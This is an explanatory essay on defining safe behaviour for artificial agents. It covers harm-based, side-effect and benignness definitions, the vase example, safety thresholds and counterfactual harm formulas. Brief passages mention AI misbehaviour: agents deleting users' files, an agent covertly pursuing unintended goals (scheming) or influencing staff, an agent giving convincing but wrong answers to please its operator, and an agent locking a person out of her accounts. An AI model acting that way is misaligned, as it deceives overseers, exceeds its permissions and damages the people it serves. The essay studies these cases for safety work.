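# Defining safe and benign behaviour for artificial agents: avoiding harm and avoiding side effects

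## What a definition of safe behaviour has to settle

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses its own actions from what it observes, such as a delivery robot or a program that edits files or books travel for someone. The people who build and regulate such agents want to call some of them safe, but the word has no settled meaning. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, found no clear consensus, in practice or in academic work, about what makes an AI system safe. Researchers at a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop offered definitions ranging from the specific, that a car never exceeds the speed limit, to the very general, that bad things should not happen (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025).

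This vagueness matters little in conversation but much more when someone wants to prove or test that an agent is safe, because a proof needs an exact statement to prove and a test needs a result that would count as failure. Researchers have therefore tried several ways to define safety exactly. Some definitions forbid the agent to make people worse off, others forbid it to change the world more than its task requires, and others concern what the agent has reason to do.

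### Agents, policies and runs

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) describes a repeating cycle in which the agent acts, the environment reacts, and the agent receives a new observation. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action from what it has observed, and it may take into account everything that has happened so far. The rule may be a short table or a very large neural network. A run is one complete sequence of actions and observations. One policy can produce many runs, since the environment may react differently each time and some policies choose partly at random.

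These terms are enough to define a simple safety standard. Jilk divides all possible runs into good and bad ones, and an agent meets the standard if its policy produces only good runs, however the environment reacts. Most definitions in use also use numbers.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for some person. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use the utility of the agent's user, and note that the agent may pursue a different objective without knowing anything about the user's preferences. Many agents pursue reward, a number their designers supply to express satisfaction with what the agent does. Training an agent with reward is called reinforcement learning.

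The expected value of a quantity is its average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A bet that pays ten pounds one time in five, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of two pounds, although it never pays two pounds. This difference between the average and any actual outcome matters for safety.

### A room with a vase in it

A breakable vase is a long-standing example in this subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) simplifies the case to an agent that must get from one point to another quickly, with a vase on the shortest path.

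A robot in a small room must deliver a parcel from one side to the other. The short route passes through the spot where a vase stands, and taking it breaks the vase permanently. The long route goes around the vase and takes slightly longer. The robot can also stay where it is, and after crossing it can return by either route. The room is fully described by the robot's position (one side or the other) and the vase's condition (whole or broken), so there are four states.

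| | Vase intact | Vase broken |
|---|---|---|
| Robot at start | The run begins in this state | The robot broke the vase and went back, or somebody else broke it while the robot waited |
| Robot at goal | The robot took the long way | The robot took the short way, or somebody else broke the vase |

The four states do not specify who owns the vase, whether the owner cares about it, or whether a cat would have knocked it over anyway. Only some definitions of safe behaviour need these facts.

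The vase is a useful example because the damage is avoidable. Krakovna and colleagues contrast it with the case of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A rule against every irreversible change would stop that agent from doing its task. A workable definition has to allow breaking the eggs but not the vase.

### Why "deliver the parcel safely" is incomplete

An order to deliver the parcel doesn't mention the vase. Amodei and colleagues argue that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference to all the others, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. Here, the agent might break the vase to save a few seconds. The designer could add a penalty for breaking it, but the electrical sockets and the walls would need penalties too, and nobody can list every such thing in advance.

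Telling an agent to act "safely" doesn't help it until someone defines the word. It isn't enough to define it as doing what the designers intended. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) objects to equating safety with meeting intent, because a system can fully satisfy a well-meant specification and still cause harm. The robot that takes the short way is such a system, since it delivers the parcel promptly. To rule out its route, a definition has to settle what counts as a loss, what to compare the result with, whose losses matter and how certain we must be that they won't occur.

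Safety engineers have traditionally counted damage to human health, property and the environment as harm, which would include the broken vase. Fearnley and Habli describe how discussions of AI have since extended the term to systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives a broad modern definition of safety as the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about things like goals and training data. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adopts this definition for agents. It can cover almost any loss, but it settles few cases because somebody still has to judge whether a broken vase is a harmful outcome. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a shorter list for agents that operate computers: exposed private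 information, improperly altered data, and deleted resources or disrupted services. A tester can apply that list far more easily, though it would not cover the vase.

A definition must also settle whether it judges an agent's intentions, its actions or their consequences. Jilk complains that writers on AI safety do not always separate the three. One could count the broken vase as the loss, or the robot's choice of the short way, or the fact that it had a reason to choose it. In the four-state room, these three occur together. In a room where the short way breaks the vase only now and then, a robot might take the forbidden route all week without breaking anything.

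Even when people agree on what counts as a loss, they need a baseline to judge whether an outcome is worse. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a white paper from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, lists several things that people might mean by a safe system: it causes no harm to humans, it does more good than harm, or it causes less harm than the system it replaces. A robot that injures people, but does less harm than the robot it replaces, meets the third definition but not the first.

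Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give a graver example in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A hospital reads brain scans with software that is more accurate overall than human readers. The software misses one patient's operable tumour, and he dies. Both sides agree that a human reader would probably have saved him, so his family says the hospital harmed him. The hospital might answer that using the software is the best policy available, and that his death should be compared only with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Beckers and colleagues treat this as a disagreement about the default utility, the level of wellbeing a person may expect, and they think their definition is better for making the disagreement explicit. That seems right, but somebody still has to set the level before anyone can test the software against it.

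Whether behaviour is safe can also depend on who bears the harm. Participants in the NSF workshop observed that a robot which spills water in a laboratory does less harm than the same robot spilling water in the home of a person who needs assistance. They also observed that one bad driver causes less harm than a fleet of autonomous vehicles that share a fault. Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" caused by the use of AI, and then asks to whom the risk is unacceptable and in light of what other considerations. He regards this as a social question that the people affected, or their representatives, should help decide. In the room example, a utility function that describes only the person waiting for the parcel will recommend the short way because it saves that person a few seconds, even though the owner of the vase loses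 it.

### How certain the absence of loss must be

Habli doubts that freedom from unacceptable risk is ever quite certain, and he wants engineers to state how confident they are in it and what assumptions they are making. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on earlier technological disasters, sets a stricter aim for safety analysis, which is to eliminate loss, given the analysis's assumptions and its model of the system, rather than only hold it below some tolerable probability. Eliminating loss is easy in the four-state room, because the long way never breaks the vase. In a real room, people move the furniture and sensors fail, so a claim to have eliminated loss is only as reliable as the match between the model and the room.

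Research on safe reinforcement learning has turned such aims into formulas. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ones. Three of them cap an expected value:

- the total cost of a run,
- the number of visits to forbidden states, or
- the cost at each step.

Another caps the probability that the agent ever enters a forbidden state during the run. The remaining three require a limit on either the total cost or the cost at every step to hold with probability 1. In one version, the limit can vary from step to step.

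Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), who trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone, stress in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a cap on expected total cost is not equivalent to a cap on the probability of a collision. Suppose one policy makes a drone collide once in one flight out of ten, while another makes it collide ten times in one flight out of a hundred. Both average 0.1 collisions per flight, but the chance of a flight with any collision is 10 per cent under the first policy and 1 per cent under the second.

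Wachi and colleagues state that the probability of at least one violation never exceeds the expected number of violations. Holding the expected number of collisions to 0.01 per flight therefore holds the probability of a collision to 1 per cent or less. Capping the probability at 1 per cent does not limit the expected number in the same way, since the second policy meets that cap with an expected 0.1 collisions per flight. Which measure to cap depends on the damage. The probability matters if the first collision destroys the drone, but the expected number is the better measure if each collision only scratches a wall.

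A claim that a policy respects the cap can itself be uncertain. Mestres and colleagues prove a guarantee for the training process that holds with high probability and allows some violation of the constraint. The permitted violation shrinks as the agent collects more trial runs, but systematic error in its estimates leaves a remainder that more runs do not remove. A statement that the drone is safe may therefore involve two probabilities, that of a collision and that of the claim being wrong, and readers should ask for both.

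### Three families of answer

Harm-based definitions count a loss only when a person ends up worse off than a baseline, the state or course of events that the result is compared with. Richens and colleagues use what would have happened under a default action, often doing nothing, as their baseline, and call the shortfall counterfactual harm.

Side-effect definitions count any change to the world that the task did not require, whether or not it leaves anyone worse off. Krakovna and colleagues define side effects using a baseline state and a deviation measure, which quantifies how far the current state is from that baseline.

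A benign agent has no incentive to influence the world outside its task. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) look for this property in the agent's world-model, which is its model of how its actions lead to observations and rewards.

The word "benign" has other uses in the field. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* applies it to an agent's instructions and environment when they contain no attempt to manipulate it. The agents in the paper still do damage under these conditions.

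If a robot breaks a vase that nobody wanted, it has caused a side effect but harmed no one. The robot may also be benign if the room is within the bounds of its task.

The choice among these families determines what can be proved about an agent's safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) divides a safety guarantee into a safety specification, a model of how the world behaves (which need not be the agent's own model), and a verifier that shows that the system satisfies the specification within the model. Formal verification can then give a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", in the words of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). That guarantee covers only what the specification includes. A proof that the robot never breaks the vase does not show that it never scratches the floor. For example, Cohen and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions,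 that their agent, which works in a sealed room with a human operator, will probably eventually have no reason to seek power outside that room. They also concede that an operator who asks it for a solution may get one that is convincing but wrong, because the agent's reward depends on what the operator believes. They consider this failure tolerable, since the operator can discover the error and try again. Their theorem does not rule it out, because a wrong answer inside the room does not violate their definition of benignness.

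## Choosing what counts as a loss

A definition of safety has to specify which losses it covers. The narrowest serious option is to count only injury to people. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, from 1942, has roughly this scope: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Under such a definition, the delivery robot can break the vase and still count as safe, as long as nobody is hurt.

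A definition of safety that counts only injuries is easy to test, because people mostly agree about what an injury is, and hospitals and employers already keep records of them. But it would count a robot as safe even if it burned down a house while the family was out.

### People, property and the environment

Safety engineers count more kinds of loss as harm. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish Guide 51 for the committees that draft safety standards. Its first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), defined harm as physical injury or damage to health or property. The 1999 edition added damage to the environment, and its wording remains in *harm* (2013), an entry in the online technical dictionary Electropedia. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects*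 (2014), dropped the word "physical", so harm is now "injury or damage to the health of people", or damage to property or the environment. ISO/IEC confirmed this edition in July 2025.

Fearnley and Habli write that, in practice, engineers have concentrated on direct and often physical damage such as deaths, burns and broken bones. Engineers have also counted severe psychological injury, and they study how a cluttered cockpit display can overload a pilot.

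### What "unacceptable" adds

Defining safety takes more than defining harm, because almost every useful machine eventually harms somebody. The 1990 guide defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", a phrase Habli later applied to AI. Risk here combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

Without the word "unacceptable", the definition would require zero risk, which no product could achieve. ISO/IEC say it is a misunderstanding that "safe" means protected from all hazards. They advise standards committees to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because buyers might take "safety" as a promise that nothing can hurt them.

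The 2014 guide replaces "unacceptable" with "not tolerable" and treats the two as synonyms. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The guide lists other considerations too, including what is achievable, whether the product suits its purpose, and cost. The 1990 edition had already separated estimating a risk, which is empirical science, from judging whether the risk is acceptable, which depends on the society concerned. Two engineers can therefore agree on how many people a robot will injure each year and still disagree about whether it is safe.

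Whether a robot counts as safe can also change while the robot stays the same. ISO/IEC want committees to review the tolerable level of risk when new technology makes improvements affordable. If a cheap sensor that would prevent most collisions comes onto the market, a robot without one may stop counting as safe.

Whether an act causes harm should be judged separately from whether it is acceptable. A surgeon who makes an incision harms the patient on purpose, but Habli notes that the expected benefit may justify it, so the risk may be acceptable.

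Habli's definition is harder to apply to general-purpose AI. Estimating a risk requires a stated use, and he observes that developers of general-purpose systems often deliberately avoid stating one. The organisations that deploy these systems have a use in mind, but they often can't see the model or its training data, so they struggle to estimate how likely harm is.

### A definition with thresholds

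One way to make "unacceptable" exact is to put numbers on it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) do this in a draft safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Theirs concerns a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in places such as car factories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 model to write some of the robots' software.

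The case defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than 10 million dollars, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products built with the agent. Its main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm over the next three months. The three-month period most naturally refers to when the agent does the work, so harm from that work counts even if it appears years later.

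Barrett and colleagues use these figures in place of "severe harm", the much vaguer term in the Google DeepMind safety case they started from. Reviewers took that term to mean losses above a billion dollars, a threshold that Barrett and colleagues say many customers would find far too high. The table applies their own definition to some possible results of the agent's code, where a casualty means an injured person.

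| Result | Unacceptable harm? |
|---|---|
| A robot kills one worker | Yes |
| A robot breaks one worker's arm | No, unless it costs more than $10m |
| Robots injure two workers in different years | Yes, if the count covers all the products together |
| A fault costs a customer $9m | No |
| A chemical spill costs $12m to clean up | Yes, because of the cost |
| A chemical spill kills fish and costs little to clean up | No |
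| A robot breaks a vase | No |

The engineering definition lists the environment separately, but here damage to it counts only when it costs money or hurts people. Harm to privacy or mental wellbeing and unfair treatment are not separate categories of loss either. When Barrett and colleagues compared the case with guidance on malicious employees, they found that they had paid little attention to leaks of commercial secrets and had not considered that the agent might influence staff for the worse.

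A threshold also treats losses just below it very differently from losses just above it. An agent certain to cause a $9 million loss would meet the claim, while an agent with a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing an $11 million loss would fail it, although its expected loss is $2,200. The definition treats all losses above the threshold alike, so one death and a hundred deaths count the same. A company that cared about these differences would need several thresholds, each with its own probability limit.

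Barrett and colleagues argue for only part of the draft's main claim. They allot half of the 1 in 10,000 to harm from human malice, a quarter to the agent's mistakes, and a quarter to scheming, meaning that the agent covertly pursues a goal its owner did not intend. They leave malice and mistakes to other safety cases, and much of the evidence on scheming has yet to be gathered. They also list the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open weakness. The definition of harm is still usable, because an accident investigator could apply most of it without needing clarification. But the definition doesn't settle Habli's question of who finds the risk unacceptable. The thresholds follow RobotCorp's own safety requirements, though workers at its customers' factories would also stand next to the robots.

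### How the word "safety" widened

Many people who write about AI safety now count much more than death and property damage as harm. Fearnley and Habli explain the change with an idea from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning over time. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. It later came to cover milder acts, such as single incidents (which Haslam calls vertical creep), and new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work (horizontal creep).

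They find both kinds of creep in AI, classing concern for mental wellbeing as vertical and concern for systemic injustice and existential risk as horizontal. For example, the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, included biased outputs and influence on democracy among the properties relevant to safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, wanted the UK government's definition to be broad, and its own list of harms included poor labour practices in the supply chain.

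Fearnley and Habli attribute much of this to the technology. A traditional control system for a nuclear plant had clear boundaries and could fail in a limited number of ways. A chatbot talks to very large numbers of people and adapts to each one, so it can cause kinds of damage that people had no reason to include in the older definitions.

The main argument for the wider use of "safety" is that an assessor who looks only for physical damage will miss other harms and how they interact. Fearnley and Habli add that a broad concept forces developers to specify which harms they have considered, for whom, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Developers could leave this out of a safety case when "safety" obviously meant injury.

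Fearnley and Habli cite critics who think the word "safety" now covers too much. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at Oxford, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety regulator also being responsible for discrimination and for retaining workers who had been laid off. Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the expansion is progress, but warn that a concept covering everything could become useless in practice.

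The wider use seems right as a guide to what assessors should look for. It works less well as a definition to test against, because "systemic injustice" does not specify which results count as failure. Someone would first have to choose something measurable, such as a gap in loan refusals between two groups, and the test would then cover only that.

Human agency is people's capacity to make their own decisions and shape their own future, and its loss is even harder to define. Fearnley and Habli note that people who worry about existential risk fear the erosion of agency and autonomy as well as extinction. They quote the AI researcher Richard Ngo's concern that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future.

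The same loss can happen on a small scale. Suppose an agent manages a woman's money better than she did, then changes the passwords so that she cannot interfere. Her savings grow and nobody is injured, so there is no harm under the engineering definition. Comparing her wellbeing with a baseline might not show any harm either, unless wellbeing includes control over her own affairs. Under a criterion of lost agency, locking her out of her accounts would count as the loss.

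Fearnley and Habli describe this concern but don't propose a way to measure it. An obvious measure, counting the options a person has left, would treat the loss of one brand of jam like the loss of a vote. People also give up control willingly, as when they take a taxi, so the definition would have to distinguish chosen transfers of control from unchosen ones.

### A list of facts to preserve

Another approach avoids measuring harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, asked how a computer program could obey Asimov's rule. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up. Barrett and colleagues cite recent incidents similar to the second example, in which OpenAI models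 deleted the contents of hard disks.

Weld and Etzioni let their agent use any plan that achieves its goal and breaks no rule. They decided against giving it a utility function over states of the world because it might then have to compare every possible plan to find the best one. The agent describes the world as a set of facts, such as "the vase is intact". They assume that it knows all the relevant facts at the start, that only its own actions change them, and that those actions have predictable effects.

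The stronger of their two rules is called dont-disturb, and it applies to some condition C. Write W₀ for the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wⱼ for the state after the jth action in a plan of n actions. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every object x that C could describe and every step j from 1 to n:

*if C is true of x in W₀, then C is true of x in Wⱼ.*

The agent must never make C false where it was true, but it has no duty to make C true anywhere else. If the condition is that a colleague's files stay private, and one of them was public from the start, the agent doesn't have to make that file private. This also means that a set of dont-disturb rules can never contradict itself, because in the world Weld and Etzioni assume, an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them.

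In the full-disk example, the condition is that each document either has a copy on backup tape or still exists as a file. Before the planning program adds a deletion to its plan, it checks whether the deletion would violate this condition. If the document has no backup, the program can add a step to back it up first, or it can reject the deletion and look for another way to free space. If no permitted plan exists, the agent refuses the order.

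The weaker rule, restore, concerns only the final state Wₙ. If C was true of x at the start, it must be true again at the end, unless the agent's goal requires it to be false. For instance, an agent may decompress old mail files to search them, as long as it recompresses them afterwards. Dont-disturb takes priority over orders, which take priority over restore.

If "the vase is intact" falls under dont-disturb, the robot takes the long way, and if a door on that route is locked, it refuses to deliver the parcel. Under restore, Weld and Etzioni's program first plans the delivery without considering tidiness, then adds whatever cleaning up it can. It might therefore choose the short way in the first stage, break the vase, and have no way to repair it in the second. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that their method can fail like this, but report that it did not in the cases they investigated, partly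 because most messes in kitchens and computer systems are reversible. Anything the agent cannot put back therefore belongs under dont-disturb.

Neither rule mentions a person or anyone's wellbeing. Whoever writes the list decides beforehand what would be harmful, and the agent only has to check facts, which it can do quickly. But the list doesn't protect anything its author forgot to include. The rules also don't cover the second half of Asimov's law, about harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered having the agent enforce the rules on other people too, but they suspected that users would find this extremely annoying and that the agent might spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

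The broadest option is to count every change that the task did not require as a loss. A scratch on the floor then counts even if nobody thought to list it. This approach requires a measure of the size of each change, such as Krakovna and colleagues' deviation measure, but a large change is not necessarily a bad one. Moving all the furniture in a room may alter more facts than switching off one patient's ventilator. Somebody must also decide what the task requires. Weld and Etzioni met this problem when they considered how many eggs a cook may break to make an omelette. They suggested telling the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but finding the plan that uses the least might again require examining every plan.

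### Whether safety should outrank every benefit

A don't-disturb rule overrides an order no matter how much good the order would do. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022, posted as So8res), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to giving safety that kind of priority. He argues that ordinary engineering does not treat safety as infinitely more important than everything else. He is writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. He worries that the word "safety" leads researchers to count a harmless but useless system as a success, when the hard part is building one that is both safe and powerful enough to matter.

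He sets a low bar himself, calling an AGI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not regard that as a good result, but he expects that anyone who could get the risk of a truly powerful system down to 50 per cent would have solved most of the problem and could then reduce the risk much further. This prediction about research gives nobody a reason to deploy a system at 50 per cent. One reader replied that safety is better understood as an ongoing process, with layers such as monitoring, than as a property of a single system that doesn't destroy the world.

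Soares's objection does count against dont-disturb. If the parcel contains insulin and the longer route is closed, the robot should break the vase, but a strict rule forbids it. Weld and Etzioni asked whether an agent could handle such trade-offs without the heavy computation they had tried to avoid. The objection has less force against the engineering definition, because what counts as a tolerable risk already depends on a product's purpose and cost.

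But including the benefits in the meaning of "safe" makes the word less informative. Two robots with the same accident rate could receive different verdicts because one is more useful, and a reader who saw only the verdicts would not know the rates were equal. Fearnley and Habli report a similar argument, that mixing safety with other valuable properties makes it harder to assess the trade-offs between them. It is clearer to define the loss without mentioning benefits, then state separately how much risk of it is acceptable and in return for what. In the RobotCorp case, anyone who thinks 1 in 10,000 is too strict for a robot that saves lives can then argue for a different figure without changing the definition of harm.

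## Defining harm to a person

Weld and Etzioni's rules protect a list of facts. A definition of harm starts from a person's wellbeing, so it needs no such list, but it needs a baseline to compare that wellbeing with.

Most philosophers who write about harm start from the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off overall had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Suppose the delivery robot takes the short way and breaks the vase. If the robot had not taken the short way, the owner would still have her vase, so the robot harmed her. But if her cat was about to knock the vase over, she would have lost it anyway, so the robot did not harm her.

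The comparison is with how the person would have fared without the action, not with how she was before it. A patient who gets worse during a treatment may still owe her life to it, because she would have got worse faster without it.

Richens and colleagues turned the account into a formula. The phrase "had the agent not performed it" is vague, since a robot that doesn't take the short way might take the long way or stay where it is, so their formula requires a specified default action. The natural default is a placebo when measuring the harm a medicine does, and whatever standard clinical practice recommends in a negligence claim.

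### Working out what would have happened

Nobody can observe how the same patient fares both with a drug and without it. Richens and colleagues infer the missing outcome with a structural causal model, a set of equations that determine each variable from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors, such as a patient's genes. The model also assigns a probability to each combination of background factors.

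Suppose a patient takes a drug and dies, and we want to know the probability that this patient would have lived without it. The death rules out every combination of background factors under which the patient would have survived the drug. For each remaining combination, we replace taking the drug with the default action and work out the outcome again.

Write a for the action the agent took, ā for the default action, x for the circumstances that the action could not affect, and y for the outcome. U is the person's utility. For each outcome y′ that the default action might have produced, P(y′) is its probability given a, x and y. The counterfactual harm is

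*h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y′) × max(0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y))*

where the sum runs over every possible y′. The difference in utility is how much better off the person would have been under the default action. Taking the larger of that difference and zero means that only the cases in which she is worse off count, so a possible gain cannot cancel a possible loss. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. To find the expected harm of an action before taking it, one averages h over the outcomes that the action might produce.

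### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues illustrate the formula with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments therefore have a recovery rate of 80 per cent. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 because it kills no one who would otherwise have lived.

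Their causal model has three independent background factors. Half of all patients are robust, meaning they recover without help. Treatment 1 fails on 40 per cent of patients, and 20 per cent have a fatal allergy to treatment 2. The table shows what happens to 100 typical patients.

| Patients | Number | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no allergy | 40 | Live | Live | Live |
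| Robust, allergic | 10 | Live | Live | Die |
| Not robust, treatment 1 works, no allergy | 24 | Die | Live | Live |
| Not robust, treatment 1 works, allergic | 6 | Die | Live | Die |
| Not robust, treatment 1 fails, no allergy | 16 | Die | Die | Live |
| Not robust, treatment 1 fails, allergic | 4 | Die | Die | Die |

Let survival have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, with no treatment as the default action. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died untreated, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills 20 of every 100 patients, and 10 of those 20 would have lived untreated. The harm to a patient who died after treatment 2 is therefore 0.5, the probability that she would have lived untreated. The expected harm before treatment is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

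Treatment 2 makes up for this by saving 40 of the people who would have died, while treatment 1 saves 30. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2, or 0.3 for both. This equals the increase in the survival rate under each treatment, from 0.5 to 0.8.

Richens and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that the expected benefit of an action minus its expected harm always equals its expected utility minus that of the default action. In any single case, the action leaves the person better off, worse off or equally well off compared with the default, so the benefit minus the harm is the difference between the two utilities. Averaging over all cases gives the theorem.

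An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm. If an action adds the same amount to harm and to benefit, expected utility doesn't change, and the agent has no reason to avoid the action.

### Putting a price on harm

To make an agent care about the difference, Richens and colleagues replace its utility with a harm-penalised utility:

*V = U − λh*

The number λ is the agent's harm aversion. An agent with λ = 0 is indifferent to harm, and one with a positive λ requires 1 + λ units of benefit for every unit of harm it causes. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the agent now chooses treatment 1, as the doctors do.

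It may also accept a lower survival rate. If only 15 per cent of patients had the allergy, treatment 2 would save 85 per cent and its harm would be 0.075. An agent with λ above two thirds would still choose treatment 1, which saves 80 per cent. Whether that choice is right depends on how much worse one thinks it is to kill a patient than to let the patient die of the disease, which the formula does not determine.

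Harm aversion differs from risk aversion, which is a preference for predictable financial results. Richens and colleagues show this with an AI assistant that manages an 80-dollar investment for Alice. The investment returns 100 dollars on average, with a standard deviation of 100 dollars. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds 10 dollars whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and return her 80 dollars.

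An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the stake by 20, so if Alice would have lost 100 dollars, she now loses 2,000. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a penalty for variance, never makes the trade that would leave Alice 10 dollars better off in every case. It enlarges the stake when its risk aversion is low and cancels the investment when its risk aversion is higher. It treats the market's ups and downs as though it had caused them, so it gives up part of Alice's expected return to get rid of them. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. By that comparison the 10-dollar trade does no harm, and the assistant chooses it if λ is above about 12.

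But below that level, the harm-averse assistant also multiplies the stake by 20. The expected gain is 1,900 dollars, and the expected harm is about 158 dollars. An agent that demands 10 extra dollars of benefit for every dollar of harm would still take this bet, and Alice might object strongly. Penalising harm doesn't forbid it, so the strength of a guarantee based on a harm-penalised utility depends on the choice of λ.

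### A default level of wellbeing

Beckers and colleagues define harm with a default utility instead of a default action. Their definition has two conditions, and a third for what they call strict harm. An action harms a person if:

- **H1:** the person's actual utility is below the default utility; and
- **H2:** there is some alternative action such that doing the actual one, rather than the alternative, caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

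It strictly harms her if, in addition:

- **H3:** the alternative would not in fact have led to an outcome worse than the actual one.

An action can meet one of H2 and H3 without meeting the other because of what Beckers and colleagues mean by "caused". Under the simplest test of causation, which lawyers call the but-for test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. Beckers and colleagues use a more permissive test from Halpern's earlier work. The investigator still changes the action and checks the outcome, but may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. Under H3, the investigator cannot hold those facts fixed and must consider everything that would have followed from the alternative.

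H2 also requires a better outcome to compare with. Without that requirement, a surgeon who gave an incurable patient a few more good years would count as having harmed him, because the patient's utility would still be below a healthy person's.

### Losses that would have happened anyway

Both accounts have to deal with pre-emption, in which one cause produces a loss just before another would have. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body and would have killed him. Without the heart attack he would have died a moment later, so on the counterfactual comparative account the heart attack did not harm him, though most people would say it did.

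Beckers and colleagues solve this with a variable for whether the cannonball killed Batman. It did not, because he was already dead. If we hold that variable fixed and remove the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and H2 holds. If the default is that Batman is alive, H1 holds too, and the heart attack harmed him.

The basic formula of Richens and colleagues would give zero harm here, because Batman dies under the default too. For such cases they have a second version that counts only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. To find the direct harm that Alice does, they ignore her effect on Eve. They compare the actual outcome with one in which Alice doesn't steal the clubs and Eve still does what she actually did, which was not to steal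 them. Bob would then still have his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives the person building the model too much freedom, because Richens and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the routes. Richens and colleagues reply with two cases. In one, Alice steals a dollar from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing two. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot stop her, shoots him so that he dies without pain. The cases have the same causal structure, but people tend to think that Alice harmed Bob by robbing him but not by shooting him. Richens and colleagues conclude that no single formula applied to the causal structure can give both answers. The direct harm matters in the robbery, while the total harm, including what Alice prevented, matters in the shooting.

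That pair is a good reason to think that "Did she harm him?" can mean two different things, but the complaint remains. If a company's robot injures someone while preventing something worse, the company will prefer to count the total harm and the injured person will prefer to count the direct harm. A safety standard would have to specify in advance which one it uses.

### Harming and failing to benefit

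Bradley's other main objection concerns omissions. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that Batman has harmed him. This seems wrong, since Batman has only failed to do him a favour.

Both accounts solve this problem with a default. For Richens and colleagues, Batman's default action is not to give Robin the clubs. That is what he did, so the harm is zero. Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at Robin's level without the clubs. Robin isn't below that level, so H1 fails.

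Whether withholding a benefit harms someone can depend on what that person normally expects. If Batman is a professional golfer and Robin, his caddy, has received new clubs every season for years, Beckers and colleagues find it plausible that Robin may expect a set, in which case Batman harms him by keeping the clubs. They make the same point about tipping. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get one, but not in European countries where nobody expects to tip. The actions, the causal structure and even the utilities can be identical in both cases.

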